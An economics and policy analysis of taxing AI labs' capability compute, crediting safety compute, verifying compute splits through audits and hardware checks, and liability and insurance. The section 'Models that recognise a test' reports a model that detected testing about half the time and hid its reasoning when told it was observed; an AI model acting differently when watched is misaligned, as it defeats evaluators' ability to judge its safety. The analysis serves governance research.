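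Strict definitions of safety work can also misprice mixed projects. Suppose each unit of a project prevents harm of 8 as safety work and causes harm of 3 as capability work, so the lab should receive 5. If the authority refuses the claim, the lab pays 3, which leaves it 8 short of the correct payment. If the authority accepts the claim and pays the full reward, the lab receives 8, which is 3 too much. Refusing the claim is therefore the larger mistake for this project.

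The argument for over-counting depends on how many claims are fake. A pure capability project that passes as safety work receives 8 when it should pay 3, an error of 11. Because the loss grows with the square of the error, a few fakes can add more loss than many rejected honest claims. The table shows the average squared error for a group of borderline claims, some mixed and some fake, so lower is better.

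| Share of claims that are fake | Refund of 11 (lab receives 8) | Refund of 3 (lab pays nothing) | No refund (lab pays 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 23 | 58 |
| 30% | 43 | 20 | 45 |
| 50% | 65 | 17 | 32 |
| 90% | 110 | 11 | 6 |

Refunding only the tax is the best of the three policies when fakes make up between about 13 and 81 percent of borderline claims. The calculation assumes that labs respond equally strongly on both kinds of project, which nobody has checked. Still, an authority that suspects a good deal of cheating, but doesn't know how much, has reason to choose this middle option. The stricter approach of Westover and Sheffield suits their purpose better, because they want to limit how fast labs go, and any capability work that slips through weakens the limit.

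### What relabelling does to a credit

A larger refund increases the share of fake safety compute. Suppose that for every unit of real safety compute a credit induces, labs relabel three units of capability compute as safety. Only a quarter of the money then goes to real safety compute. With a refund of 11 per unit, the authority gives back 44 to get one real unit.

Whether this merely wastes money depends on what the labs would have done without the credit. If the three relabelled units were going ahead anyway, the credit still reduces the harm to others by 8, and the other 33 simply goes to the labs' owners. But if the refund made those units profitable, they add harm of 9, which outweighs the benefit of the real safety work. This could easily happen with a refund larger than the tax, because a lab would then earn 8 on every capability unit it relabelled. If the refund only cancels the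 tax, cheating can at most return a lab to its position before the tax.

In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021), Chen, Liu and colleagues studied tax cuts for Chinese firms whose reported R&D spending passed a threshold. They estimated that about 24 percent of the R&D that firms reported was relabelled, or roughly one relabelled unit for every three real ones. That is much better than the ratio in the example above. But the Chinese firms had to pass off other costs as research, whereas an AI lab would only have to pass off one kind of research as another, done on the same chips and often by the same people.

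A credit also pays for safety work that labs were already doing. The example lab would collect refunds on its existing 5 units without changing anything. The authority could limit any reward above the tax to increases over a base year. If labs knew the base year in advance, they could cut safety work during it to make later increases look larger. If the base moved up every year, a lab that did more safety work this year would face a harder target next year. Using a fixed past year as the base avoids both problems, but few labs are likely to have reliable records of their safety work from such a year.

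Another defence is to make relabelling less useful. The AI Futures Project's publication rule for safety compute, described earlier, would do this. Publication would also spread any capability gains from relabelled work, so the lab would lose its private advantage but the whole industry would speed up.

### The multitask problem

Even if no lab relabelled other work as safety work, a credit could reduce safety by drawing effort away from safety work that the authority cannot measure. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). One of their examples is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which leads teachers to spend more time on what the tests cover and less on things like curiosity and creative thinking.

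In their model, an employee divides effort between a task the employer can measure and one it cannot. For an employee who doesn't mind uncertain pay, the best reward is:

best reward = (value of measured work) − (value of unmeasured work) × (unmeasured work lost per unit of measured work gained)

If the tasks do not compete, the last term is zero and the employer should pay the full value of the measured work. If they compete strongly, the reward should be small and can be negative. If the employee dislikes risk and the measure is noisy, the best reward moves closer to zero.

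Suppose that at a lab, a unit of safety compute prevents harm of 8, and a week of a senior researcher's time spent checking whether a model is fit for release prevents harm of 10. If each extra unit of safety compute takes up half a week of that time, because somebody has to design the experiment and read the results, the best payment on top of the tax refund falls from 8 to 3. If each unit takes up 0.8 weeks, the best payment is zero, and the authority should only refund the tax. At 1.1 weeks, it should not refund the tax either, because the lost checking time makes the extra experiments as harmful as capability work.

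Compute and caution can also support each other. A large experiment may produce an alarming result that persuades managers to delay a release. If each unit of safety compute prompted an extra 0.2 weeks of careful review, the best payment would be 10. Nobody outside the labs knows which effect is stronger. A credit is probably most harmful at a lab with plenty of chips and few experienced safety researchers.

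Holmström and Milgrom also found that the best bonus can be zero even for an employee who doesn't mind risk. This happens when the employee would do some work without a bonus and finds the measured and unmeasured tasks equally tiring, and when the measured work is worthless without the unmeasured work. On a fixed wage, the employee has no reason to neglect either task.

Decisions about training and release resemble that essential task. A lab could spend a fifth of its compute on safety tests, earn a large credit, find a serious warning in the results and release the model anyway. Measuring its compute would not reveal the mistake. Unlike the employee on a fixed wage, a lab makes money by hurrying. Its own fear of catastrophe makes it somewhat cautious even without a credit, but probably much less cautious than the public would want.

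The theory offers a partial remedy, which is to encourage work that cannot be measured by weakening the rewards for whatever competes with it. A tax on capability compute does this by making it less profitable to hurry, so the lab loses less by delaying. A large credit for safety compute does the opposite, because it raises the reward for an activity that competes with careful judgement. This is another reason to combine a full-strength tax with a modest credit. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest giving easily measured and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. A lab could leave release decisions to staff whose budgets do not depend on the credit.

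### What moving compute to safety could buy

Gan's allocation model is a rough guide to what extra safety compute might achieve if a regulator could see and enforce the compute split. It follows one lab through an 18-month takeoff and caps the service its customers can lose. In the main case, the cap is 11.5 percent of the service they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth. The extra safety compute is taken from customer service, so capability work keeps its 50 percent share and is not delayed.

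| Limit on lost service | Safety's share of compute | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None lost (full speed) | 5% | 75% |
| 11.5% | 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| 11.5% | 25.8% at first, then 5% | 52% |
| 11.5% | Falls in steps from over a third to 5% | 51% |
| 34.5% | Varies in steps | 36% |
| 69.1% | Varies in steps | 30% |

It is better to do safety work early, because the knowledge gained reduces every later danger and customers give up less while models are weak and compute is scarce. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the stepped rule with the 11.5 percent limit cuts it to 14 percent, and if the full-speed risk is 10 percent, the rule cuts it to about 5.

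In the model, a lab's compute doubles every six months, while safety learning depends on the share of compute spent on safety. A flat refund per unit of safety compute would therefore pay twice as much for the same share after six months, even though that share would be worth less by then. The refund per unit should instead start high and fall by at least half every six months. The case for this decline is weaker if safety learning depends on the amount of compute rather than the share.

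Gan takes the 75 percent risk from the AI Futures Project's worked example. He also uses the group's judgement that a much more cautious regime would cut the risk to 40 percent, which he interprets as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start. No measurement supports that choice, and it makes safety research look productive. He assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does. In a variant where the danger continues afterwards, a fixed rule with the 11.5 percent limit leaves the risk at 99 percent.

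The lab in the model has no aims, so it never cheats or neglects anything. Gan did not run a case with relabelling, but its effect can be calculated from his equations. Suppose the lab takes as much compute from customers as under the steady 14.8 percent rule, but uses three quarters of the supposed extra safety compute for capability work. The risk is then about 72 percent instead of 58, so customers give up the same service for about a fifth of the benefit. If all the extra compute does go to safety, but the lab stops doing half of its safety work that needs no dedicated compute, the risk is about 70 percent.

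Even honest projects can advance both safety and capability. Gan considered a regulator who must fix the shares before knowing how safety research works. With the 11.5 percent limit, this ignorance adds at most 0.15 percentage points to the risk if safety work does not advance capability. If it might, and customers can use all the compute that research frees at the end of the takeoff, the ignorance adds up to 5.9 points. Knowing in advance whether safety work advances capability would remove all of this added risk, while knowing whether safety research is unproductive would remove none of it. An authority with a limited budget for experts should therefore have them study how the credited projects affect capability.

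In the model, a unit of safety compute cuts the hazard by 25 percent more if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers, because taking it from research also slows the lab and gives safety knowledge longer to build up. But it delays when research chips can be switched to serving customers. Gan finds that research is the cheaper source once it uses more than 64 percent of a lab's compute. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, although that figure includes free users and some safety work. A deposit-refund tax also favors taking compute from research. With a refund of 11, moving a unit from capability to safety lowers the example lab's tax bill by 11, while moving one from customers lowers it by 8.

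### Credits compared with fines

When the authority sees everything, fines and credits can have the same effect on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models a company that supplies an AI model to competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. A firm loses money when its chatbot gives bad advice, and it can buy training data to make that rarer. Its target for safety investment is proportional to

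(cost of accidents / price of safety work)^(1/(1 + β))

where β measures how quickly accidents fall as data increases. If β is 1, a fine that doubles the cost of accidents and a subsidy that halves the price of safety work both raise the target by 41 percent.

Who receives a subsidy also matters. If the supplier has already made its model so safe that the firms add no further safety, subsidizing the firms achieves nothing, and the money should go to the supplier. Without a subsidy, the supplier may invest too little because it captures only part of the benefit through its fees. The paper suggests recovering some of the cost through higher taxes on the same companies, which comes close to a deposit-refund system. But the paper assumes perfect enforcement and covers everyday accidents, not catastrophes. Customers cannot punish a lab for a disaster before it happens, as they can punish a travel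 agency that has given bad advice.

*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) compares punishment and reward in a race to develop AI. In each round, a developer either takes precautions or skips them to move faster, at the risk of a disaster that wipes out its own gains. Punishment slows developers that skip precautions, but it can also hold back innovation when the risk is low enough that society would prefer faster development. Rewards speed up careful developers and, in several scenarios, keep development safe without that drawback.

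These results depend on everyone being able to see who took precautions. When conduct is hidden, a lab can cut corners to move faster and still collect the reward for being careful if its claims are believed. If audits are weak, a system of fines leaves some careless labs unpunished, and they behave as they would have without the policy. A system of credits pays those labs, and they can spend the money on more capability compute. Speeding up careful labs is also less beneficial when the danger falls on everyone, because even careful capability work adds to the risk.

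## Verifying compute use and safety claims

An authority can only tax a quantity it can confirm. It could try to confirm how much compute a lab uses, how the lab splits that compute, how good its safety work is, and how much risk it creates. Each is harder to check than the one before, but would allow a tax that follows the harm more closely.

| What the authority can verify | Tax it could then levy | How checkable it was in late 2026 |
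|---|---|---|
| Total compute | One rate on all compute, or on all R&D compute if customers' bills are reliable | Mostly checkable |
| Compute split | A charge on capability compute | Detailed proposals, little practice |
| Quality of safety work | The charge, plus a payment for safety work | Some audits, with limited access |
| Risk itself | A charge equal to the expected harm | Expert judgement only |

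### Total compute

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things outsiders can verify today or in the near future. That seems right for the amount but optimistic for the allocation.

The basic check compares the chip-hours a lab's chips could have run with the chip-hours in its logs. A lab with the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips could run 336 million chip-hours in two weeks. If its logs account for 305 million, the other 31 million, or 9 percent, were either idle or missing from the logs. Some idleness is normal, because labs keep spare machines, repair broken ones and wait for new racks to start work. In Dean and Larsen's invented example, more compute sits idle than goes to non-capability research, so a lab could hide more work under "idle" than it does in safety. Electricity readings would help detect this, since a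 busy chip draws far more power than an idle one.

Chips the authority doesn't know about are a bigger problem, and the main defence against them is the records of chip sellers and power companies. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a lab can defeat almost any limit on research inputs by doing the forbidden work on compute that nobody monitors effectively. A lab could avoid a tax on capability compute in the same way, because an audit of how it divides its compute between capability and safety work would miss any chips left out of the total.

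A developer might also split one large job into several small ones to stay under a threshold. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist propose a way for cloud providers to detect this. An authority would need such a method if it taxed only large training runs or charged heavy users a higher rate. Under a flat rate on all compute, a developer gains nothing by splitting a job.

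### Dean and Larsen's scheme for the compute split

Dean and Larsen published the most detailed scheme for verifying the split in November 2026. It has four steps.

The lab first logs every job with the details listed earlier, such as its chip-hours, owner, code and data. For customer use, the log also records whether the data is later used in training, and the lab keeps a transcript unless the customer's contract forbids it.

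Research jobs also carry links to any jobs or AI agents they started, and to the agent that started them. AI agents now launch experiments themselves, so without these links a lab could record an agent's work as ordinary use of a model, and an auditor could not trace that entry to the training experiments the agent started.

In the second step, the lab estimates how much compute was idle and sorts the rest into capability and non-capability work. In the third, it publishes the totals, along with its method, an estimate of its own error rate, and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Dean and Larsen want labs to publish through a channel that punishes false statements. They would start with the safety framework that labs must publish under SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI, and move as soon as possible to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation with serious penalties.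 They expect chief executives and boards would then check the figures more carefully, to be sure they were not lying.

American securities law already punishes some false statements about AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates American stock markets, and its enforcement director warned in October that it would act when companies' disclosures about AI fell short, according to *SEC Again Puts Disclosures In Focus* (2026), a client note from the law firm Bracewell. The SEC focuses on spending and profits, so it is unclear how it would treat a false figure for safety compute.

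In the fourth step, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen argue that this basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give labs a strong reason to cheat. Executives might lie, or employees might run projects hidden from their own leaders. A lab might also stay within the letter of the rules while it shifts work to outside companies or labels capability work as something else. With additional auditing measures, Dean and Larsen think the error could stay at about 6 percent, even if labs tried hard to cheat.

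When auditing a random sample of projects, the depth of the audit matters more than the size of the sample. A lab would describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it claims are non-capability work, with larger projects more likely to be drawn. If a fifth of the compute in this category is really capability work, the sample will almost certainly include at least one fake. But if a reader who sees only a short description recognises a fake one time in ten, the chance of catching the lab is about 45 percent. An auditor who can read the code and question the researchers should do much better with the same sample.

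### What an error of 6 percent would allow

Dean and Larsen's summary does not say what the 6 percent is a percentage of, and the tax their audit could support depends on the answer. The table uses the example lab, which owes 150 for its 50 capability units and receives 40 for its 5 safety units.

| The 6 percent is a share of | Units that could be wrong | Possible error in the charge of 150 | Possible error in the payment of 40 |
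|---|---|---|---|
| All compute | 6 | 18 (12%) | 48 (120%) |
| R&D compute | 3.3 | 10 (7%) | 26 (66%) |
| Each category's own total | 3 capability, 0.3 safety | 9 (6%) | 2.4 (6%) |

The error in the charge is tolerable in every row. But the 6 percent probably refers to all compute, because an auditor looking for hidden or mislabelled jobs would naturally compare them with everything the lab runs. If so, a lab could collect more for imaginary safety work than for real safety work. The safety shares in Dean and Larsen's example and in Anthropic's disclosure are also too small for such an audit.

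A fixed error in measuring capability work also reduces the authority's revenue, but the tax still slows the lab. Suppose the tax is 3 per unit and a lab can hide exactly 6 units of capability work and does so. It saves 18 but still pays 3 on the next unit, so it has as much reason to stop there as it would if it hid nothing. The tax slows the lab less if doing more work lets it hide more, because part of every extra unit then escapes the tax.

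If a lab receiving a credit for safety compute reported an increase from 5 units to 11, the authority could not tell whether the lab had doubled its safety work or done nothing new. An audit with this limitation could therefore support a charge on capability compute years before it could support a generous credit for safety compute.

The authority could limit its losses by capping the number of safety units that earn a payment. AI Futures Project suggests something similar for its rule that labs must spend a minimum share of compute on published safety research. The minimum would start at about 5 percent, low enough that labs would do little harm if they spent all of it on capability, and rise to perhaps 25 percent once the results looked good.

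### Evidence from networks and hardware

Dean and Larsen's logs come from the lab itself, so a rival country might not believe them, whatever the auditor said. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* sketches a system for an agreement between hostile states. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk.

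Simple devices tap the network cables that connect a data centre's servers. Each device computes a short digital fingerprint of the passing traffic, called a hash, and sends only the hash to the verifier. Nobody can reconstruct the traffic from its hash. The lab keeps the full records, and if it changed them later, their hashes would no longer match the ones the verifier holds.

Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and asks the lab for the records behind them. The lab loads these into a set of computers with no outside connection, which rerun the job and check that the result matches. The computers then release only what both sides agreed to reveal, such as whether the job was training or customer use. The lab's secrets stay on site, and neither side has to trust a chip the other made.

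Random checks take little effort because a developer that cheats has to escape every one of them. If one job in a thousand broke the rules, checking 3,000 randomly chosen jobs would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation.

The system is still a design, and Cankaya calls the document a working draft and invites experts to find mistakes in it. He believes engineers could build the system from existing components and fit it to existing chips. He wants it to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. He also assumes guards, cameras and inspections, because he doubts that seals alone will stop a capable state from tampering with the equipment. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, wrote on 1 December that the technical tools were not ready to deploy. He says he is not an expert, but his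 view is consistent with the state of Cankaya's draft.

He expects that, without such tools, a treaty to pause training would mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. A tax authority has an easier job because it can question a domestic lab's staff, demand its invoices and prosecute its managers, none of which a rival state can do. Network evidence would help it most with data centres abroad, where the earlier leakage figures suggest much of the taxed work could move.

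Cankaya thinks that figures such as a lab's total training compute, or its ratio of training to customer use, would not be detailed enough to enforce specific rules on what AI systems may do, so he wants evidence of every job. The cruder figures would be enough for a tax on total compute. But even perfect evidence of each job would not show whether an experiment was safety work, since the same calculation on the same chips can be done for safety or something else. The sealed computers could check that the job ran, but somebody would still have to judge its purpose.

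### The quality of safety work

Judging safety work takes people with access to the lab. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define four AI Assurance Levels, which tell outsiders how much confidence an audit deserves:

- Level 1 is the best of current practice. The auditor depends heavily on what the company provides and mostly examines particular systems. The paper recommends it as a minimum for frontier AI.
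- Level 2 gives the auditor more non-public information and less need to take the company's word, and covers the company as a whole. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading labs.
- Level 3 would take still less on trust, but is not yet feasible.
- Level 4 would let the auditor rule out any deception large enough to matter. It is not feasible yet either.

A larger safety credit would generally require a higher level of evidence. Level 2 evidence might be enough for a refund that only cancels the tax. For a payment on top of that, the authority would want something close to Level 4, which nobody can provide.

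An audit of the whole company could also detect safety effort that uses no chips. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see a lab's compute allocation, training processes and governance records, and to interview its staff. An auditor might learn that a manager had overruled a warning before a release, which a log of chip-hours would not show. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks as the lab changes its models. If a credit relied on a single annual inspection, the lab could reduce its safety effort for the rest of the year, so the authority would want frequent smaller checks and a new review after each major release or incident.

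Evaluators who work inside a lab could observe its safety effort more directly than any other arrangement would allow. They could examine unreleased models and see whether the safety team actually received its machines. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Amodei committed Anthropic in September to hosting independent evaluators, and that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. But the labs offered this access voluntarily and could narrow it if the evaluators' findings started to cost them money.

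Illinois is due to require audits of frontier developers from 2028, so a lab there could no longer decline one. But under the voluntary White House accord, the auditor would probably see only what a company agrees to show.

*AViD Workshop 2026* describes a young evaluation industry, including METR, Apollo and SecureBio, in which evaluators often have few resources and a limited view of how labs develop their models. A speaker from the software group OpenMined presented methods that would let an auditor examine a model without the lab handing it over. Labs might allow deeper checks if their secrets were better protected.

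As an alternative to forced publication, the AI Futures Project suggests that auditors estimate how much a lab would gain from using a safety project's discoveries in its own models. The authority could then pay a mixed project roughly what it is worth on balance, instead of accepting or rejecting the whole claim. The estimates would be uncertain, and labs would dispute them.

### Models that recognise a test

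Tests are a limited way to judge a lab's care because they measure how a model behaves during testing, and some models can now tell when they are being tested. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading it. According to the article, the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway.

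Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a lab is careful if models can recognise tests and behave well in them. Suppose that models from careful labs pass a test 90 percent of the time and models from careless labs 40 percent. An authority that initially thinks a lab is equally likely to be careful or careless should be 69 percent confident that it is careful after its model passes. If every model recognises half of the tests and always behaves well in those, the pass rates rise to 95 and 70 percent, and the authority should be only 58 percent confident after a pass.

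A failed test is as informative as before. The failure rate falls from 10 to 5 percent for careful labs' models and from 60 to 30 percent for careless labs' models. Failures are therefore half as common in the second case, but still six times as likely from a careless lab. An authority could still raise a lab's tax after a failed test, but it should be slow to cut the tax after a pass.

Paying labs when their models pass safety tests might make the problem worse. Labs train models repeatedly and keep the versions that score well. If good scores earned money, this selection would favour models that recognise tests, even if nobody at the lab intended it. Testers could make tests look more like ordinary use, but the next model may be better at telling the difference. Evidence about what the lab did, such as how many people tried to break the model and for how long, doesn't depend on the model's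 behaviour in the same way.

### Who pays the auditor

A lab that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and standard contract terms to stop labs from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want waiting periods for people who move between labs and audit firms, and urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. Another proposal would create a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies.

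Evidence from pollution control suggests that who pays auditors strongly affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories hired and paid the firms that checked their emissions. Those firms tended to report readings just under the legal limit when the true readings were higher. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. AI auditors must judge things that are much harder to measure than emissions, so they may have more room to be lenient, and the case for paying them from a pool, which a tax on labs could fund, is at least as strong.

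The authority also has to decide what to reward. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, model a regulatory market, in which the government sets targets and AI companies buy oversight from private regulators. They warn against paying regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour. Companies would adjust their behaviour to how hard the regulators looked, and the regulators would then have little reason to develop better methods. They recommend paying regulators by default and withholding payment when a regulator misses something it should have found.

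Penalizing auditors for the violations they miss would suit a compute tax, because an auditor rewarded only for catching violations would earn nothing from an honest lab. But the authority has to discover some of the misses, which means paying a second team to repeat a sample of the audits. Where the two teams disagree about whether a project was safety work, the authority would also have to decide whether the first team was negligent or the question was hard.

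### The risk itself

An authority that could verify how much risk a lab creates would no longer need proxies for that risk. The AI Futures Project proposes the closest approximation to such verification, to support a ceiling on risk. Several outside assessors would work inside each lab with employee-level access. Each would estimate the risk that the lab will create over a coming period, and the government would average the estimates, giving each assessor the same weight at every lab.

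A tax could use the same figure. If a catastrophe would cost others 1,000 and the assessors put the risk at 1 percent for the next month, the lab would owe 10. It could lower its bill by convincing the assessors that the risk had fallen. For example, it could delay a release or choose a safer but less efficient design, neither of which changes the compute split. But this charge would cover only the hazard externality, so the authority would still need a charge on speed to correct for business stealing.

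Nobody can check the risk estimates. Suppose one assessor puts a lab's risk of catastrophe at 1 percent a month and another puts it at 3 percent. A year without a catastrophe would have a probability of 89 percent on the first estimate and 69 percent on the second, so the authority would learn almost nothing from it about which was right. The AI Futures Project compares its suggested risk level with the American aviation rule that a catastrophic failure must have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. Aircraft engineers can test parts until they break and study many years of flights, but assessors of frontier AI have no such record.

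Labs would also gain a lot by influencing the estimates. If the loss to others were $10 trillion, a lab that persuaded the assessors to lower their estimate by a tenth of a percentage point would save $10 billion a month. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press the assessors to find less risk. It also worries that a hostile government could use such subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder under a compute rule that applied equally to all companies.

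### How large the penalty has to be

No audit will find every false claim, so the penalty has to make up for the ones that escape. A lab gains nothing on average from cheating if

total penalty ≥ tax saved / chance of detection

Suppose a lab could save $2 billion in tax by reporting capability compute as safety compute. If the authority has a 10 percent chance of finding out, the total penalty, including repayment of the tax, has to be at least $20 billion to deter this. With an 80 percent chance, $2.5 billion is enough, which is the $2 billion in unpaid tax plus a $0.5 billion fine. Cankaya states the same condition for treaties, where the loss from being caught times the likelihood of detection has to exceed the gain from cheating.

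A lab that hides compute from a tax gains at most the tax it avoids, even if the compute helps it win the race, because it could have used the compute openly and paid. If a hidden unit is worth more to the lab than the tax on it, the lab would have used it anyway, so hiding it saves only the tax. If it is worth less, the lab gains less than the tax by hiding it. Under a ban, the gain has no such limit, because the lab can't pay to use the compute openly.

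The penalty needed to deter relabelling rises in proportion to the credit. With a 10 percent chance of detection, the penalty per relabelled unit has to be 30 if the authority refunds only the tax of 3, and 110 if the refund is 11.

Very large penalties have two drawbacks. A lab cannot pay more than it owns, so raising a fine beyond the amount that would bankrupt it adds no deterrence. The authority will also sometimes accuse an honest lab, since a mismatch in the records may come from faulty equipment or a fair disagreement about a project. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. If 2 percent of audited honest labs wrongly received the $20 billion penalty, an audit would cost an honest lab $400 million on average, compared with $50 million under the $2.5 billion penalty. He recommends testing the system to learn which false alarms are common, and agreeing in advance on steps for closer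 investigation before anyone assigns blame.

Better detection is therefore more useful than a heavier fine. Employees may be the cheapest way to get it, because a large relabelling scheme needs many engineers to keep quiet. The AI Futures Project thinks that if penalties were harsh, staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to verify a lab's compute allocation, although it would still prefer on-site auditors.

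### Hidden capabilities and joint restraint

Verification would be useful even without a tax, because labs may hold back voluntarily if each can see that the others are doing so. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can each develop at any speed up to a maximum, while safety advances at a fixed pace below that maximum. If either firm gets ahead of safety, both risk disaster. The firms can agree to advance only as fast as safety does, and each can threaten to race if the other breaks the agreement.

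In one version of the model, each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, because labs use new AI systems internally before releasing them. A firm that secretly speeds up keeps its lead even after the rival finds out and races too. If safety advances at half the maximum speed, a one-year delay gives that firm a lead equal to six months of progress at maximum speed.

Whether restraint survives depends on how the profit from cheating compares with the profit from holding back. With a constant rate of disaster h whenever the leader is ahead of safety, the paper's formula for cheating simplifies to

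value of cheating = 1/a − (1/a − 1/b) × e^(−a × delay)

where a = r − α + βg + h and b = r − α + β + h. Here r is the rate at which firms discount the future, α is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profits, β is how fast its rival's progress lowers them, and g is the speed of safety as a fraction of the maximum. The value of holding back is 1/(r − g(α − β)). The table gives the longest delay at which neither firm gains by cheating, with invented values of 0.4 for r, 0.5 for α, 0.3 for β and 0.5 for g.

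| Disaster rate when ahead of safety, per year | Longest delay at which restraint survives |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | None, even with almost no delay |
| 12% | 5.5 months |
| 15% | 15 months |
| 20% | 39 months |
| 25% or more | Any delay |

The inputs are illustrative, but the pattern follows from the paper's results. When the danger is low, the firms race no matter how quickly they learn about each other, and when it is very high, they can hold back no matter how long the delay. In between, faster verification can let them hold back. At a disaster rate of 12 percent, the agreement would survive a two-week delay but not a six-month one. Fudenberg and Koh give embedded evaluators such as METR as an example of how firms could shorten the delay.

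This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. In their model, teams choose a safety level once, so a leader that learns its lead is small can only cut its precautions. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond over time, and the prospect of a response deters cheating. Real labs can respond too, but a lab that learns it is slightly behind may still be tempted to hurry. An evaluator could reduce that danger by reporting only whether each lab has kept to the agreed pace, not how capable its models are.

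Faster information makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Whatever the delay, the model also has an equilibrium in which both firms race, because neither wants to slow down while it expects the other to race. A charge on capability compute would help, since it makes racing less profitable whatever a lab expects of its rivals. The model also assumes that a rival always learns of a secret speed-up once the delay is over. If an audit had only a 10 percent chance of exposing one, the threat to race in response would deter much less, and the labs would need the same accurate checks that the tax authority needs.

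## Charging for outcomes or limiting speed when effort stays hidden

An authority that cannot observe safety effort could instead charge labs for what goes wrong or limit how fast they develop AI. Regulators of water pollution face a similar choice when they cannot measure the pollution from each source. *Nonpoint Pollution Control* lists options including taxes on inputs, random fines, and charging every polluter for the total pollution in the water. A compute tax is a tax on an input. The alternatives need less evidence of effort, but most depend on something else the authority may not have.

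### Liability

Liability makes a lab pay for harm after it happens. In theory it works better than a compute tax, because every precaution, including a delayed release or a manager's refusal to trust an odd test result, lowers the lab's expected bill. A court only has to establish what the harm cost and who caused it, so nobody has to sort compute jobs into safety and capability work.

The weakness, as with very large fines, is that a lab cannot pay more than it owns. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A person with assets of $30,000 treats an accident that causes $100,000 in harm the same as one that causes $30,000. Such people take too little care and take up dangerous activities they would avoid if they had to pay in full.

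Suppose a catastrophe would cost others $10 trillion and a lab is worth $300 billion. A precaution that lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points prevents $10 billion of expected harm but cuts the lab's expected liability by only $0.3 billion, so the lab would refuse to spend $1 billion on it. Liability adds nothing to the lab's caution if the catastrophe would also destroy the lab, because it would lose its $300 billion whether or not a court ordered it to pay. Liability works best for serious accidents that the lab and the courts would survive.

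Shavell finds that the problem is smaller under a negligence rule, which makes injurers pay only if they took too little care. Suppose a precaution costs a lab $10 billion and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion accident from 10 to 2 percent, and the lab is worth $110 billion. If the lab must pay for every accident, the precaution saves it 8 percent of $110 billion on average, or $8.8 billion, so it refuses. If it must pay only when careless, the precaution removes its entire 10 percent chance of paying, which saves it $11 billion on average, so it agrees. But a court can apply this rule only if it can tell how careful the lab was. It can demand internal documents that a tax authority might never see, though only after an accident.

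Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed making developers pay, before a catastrophe happens, part of the damages they would be unable to pay afterward. When an AI system causes a modest harm that its developer can pay for, and the same conduct could have led to a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. Suppose a lab's practices create a 0.1 percent chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected loss of $10 billion, and a 10 percent chance of a near miss that ends in court. Damages of $100 billion for the near miss would make the lab's expected payment equal to that $10 billion loss, and a lab worth $300 billion could pay them.

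The proposal works only if near misses are common enough. If the chance of one were 1 percent, the damages would have to be $1 trillion, which the lab again could not pay. The court would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that did not happen, which is no easier for a judge than for an expert assessor. And a lab could pay less in damages by making near misses harder to notice. Still, a near miss that hurts an outsider gives the victim a reason to sue, which a compute tax does not do.

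Shavell considers several other remedies. Courts can extend liability to wealthier parties who can control the injurer, which for a lab might mean a parent company or a large investor. A government can require minimum assets, but that shuts out firms that could afford the expected harm but not the worst case, and no lab has $10 trillion. Prison can deter people whose assets are too small for liability to deter them, but it is expensive. According to Scripps News, a federal bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposes up to 20 years in prison for developers who violate a ban on artificial superintelligence. That penalty would not apply to a lab that carelessly builds a permitted system.

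### Insurance

A government could also require labs to insure against the harm they might cause. A lab would then pay a yearly premium instead of damages it cannot afford. If insurers can see how careful each lab is, they charge careful labs less, and Shavell shows that compulsory insurance then leads labs to take the right amount of care.

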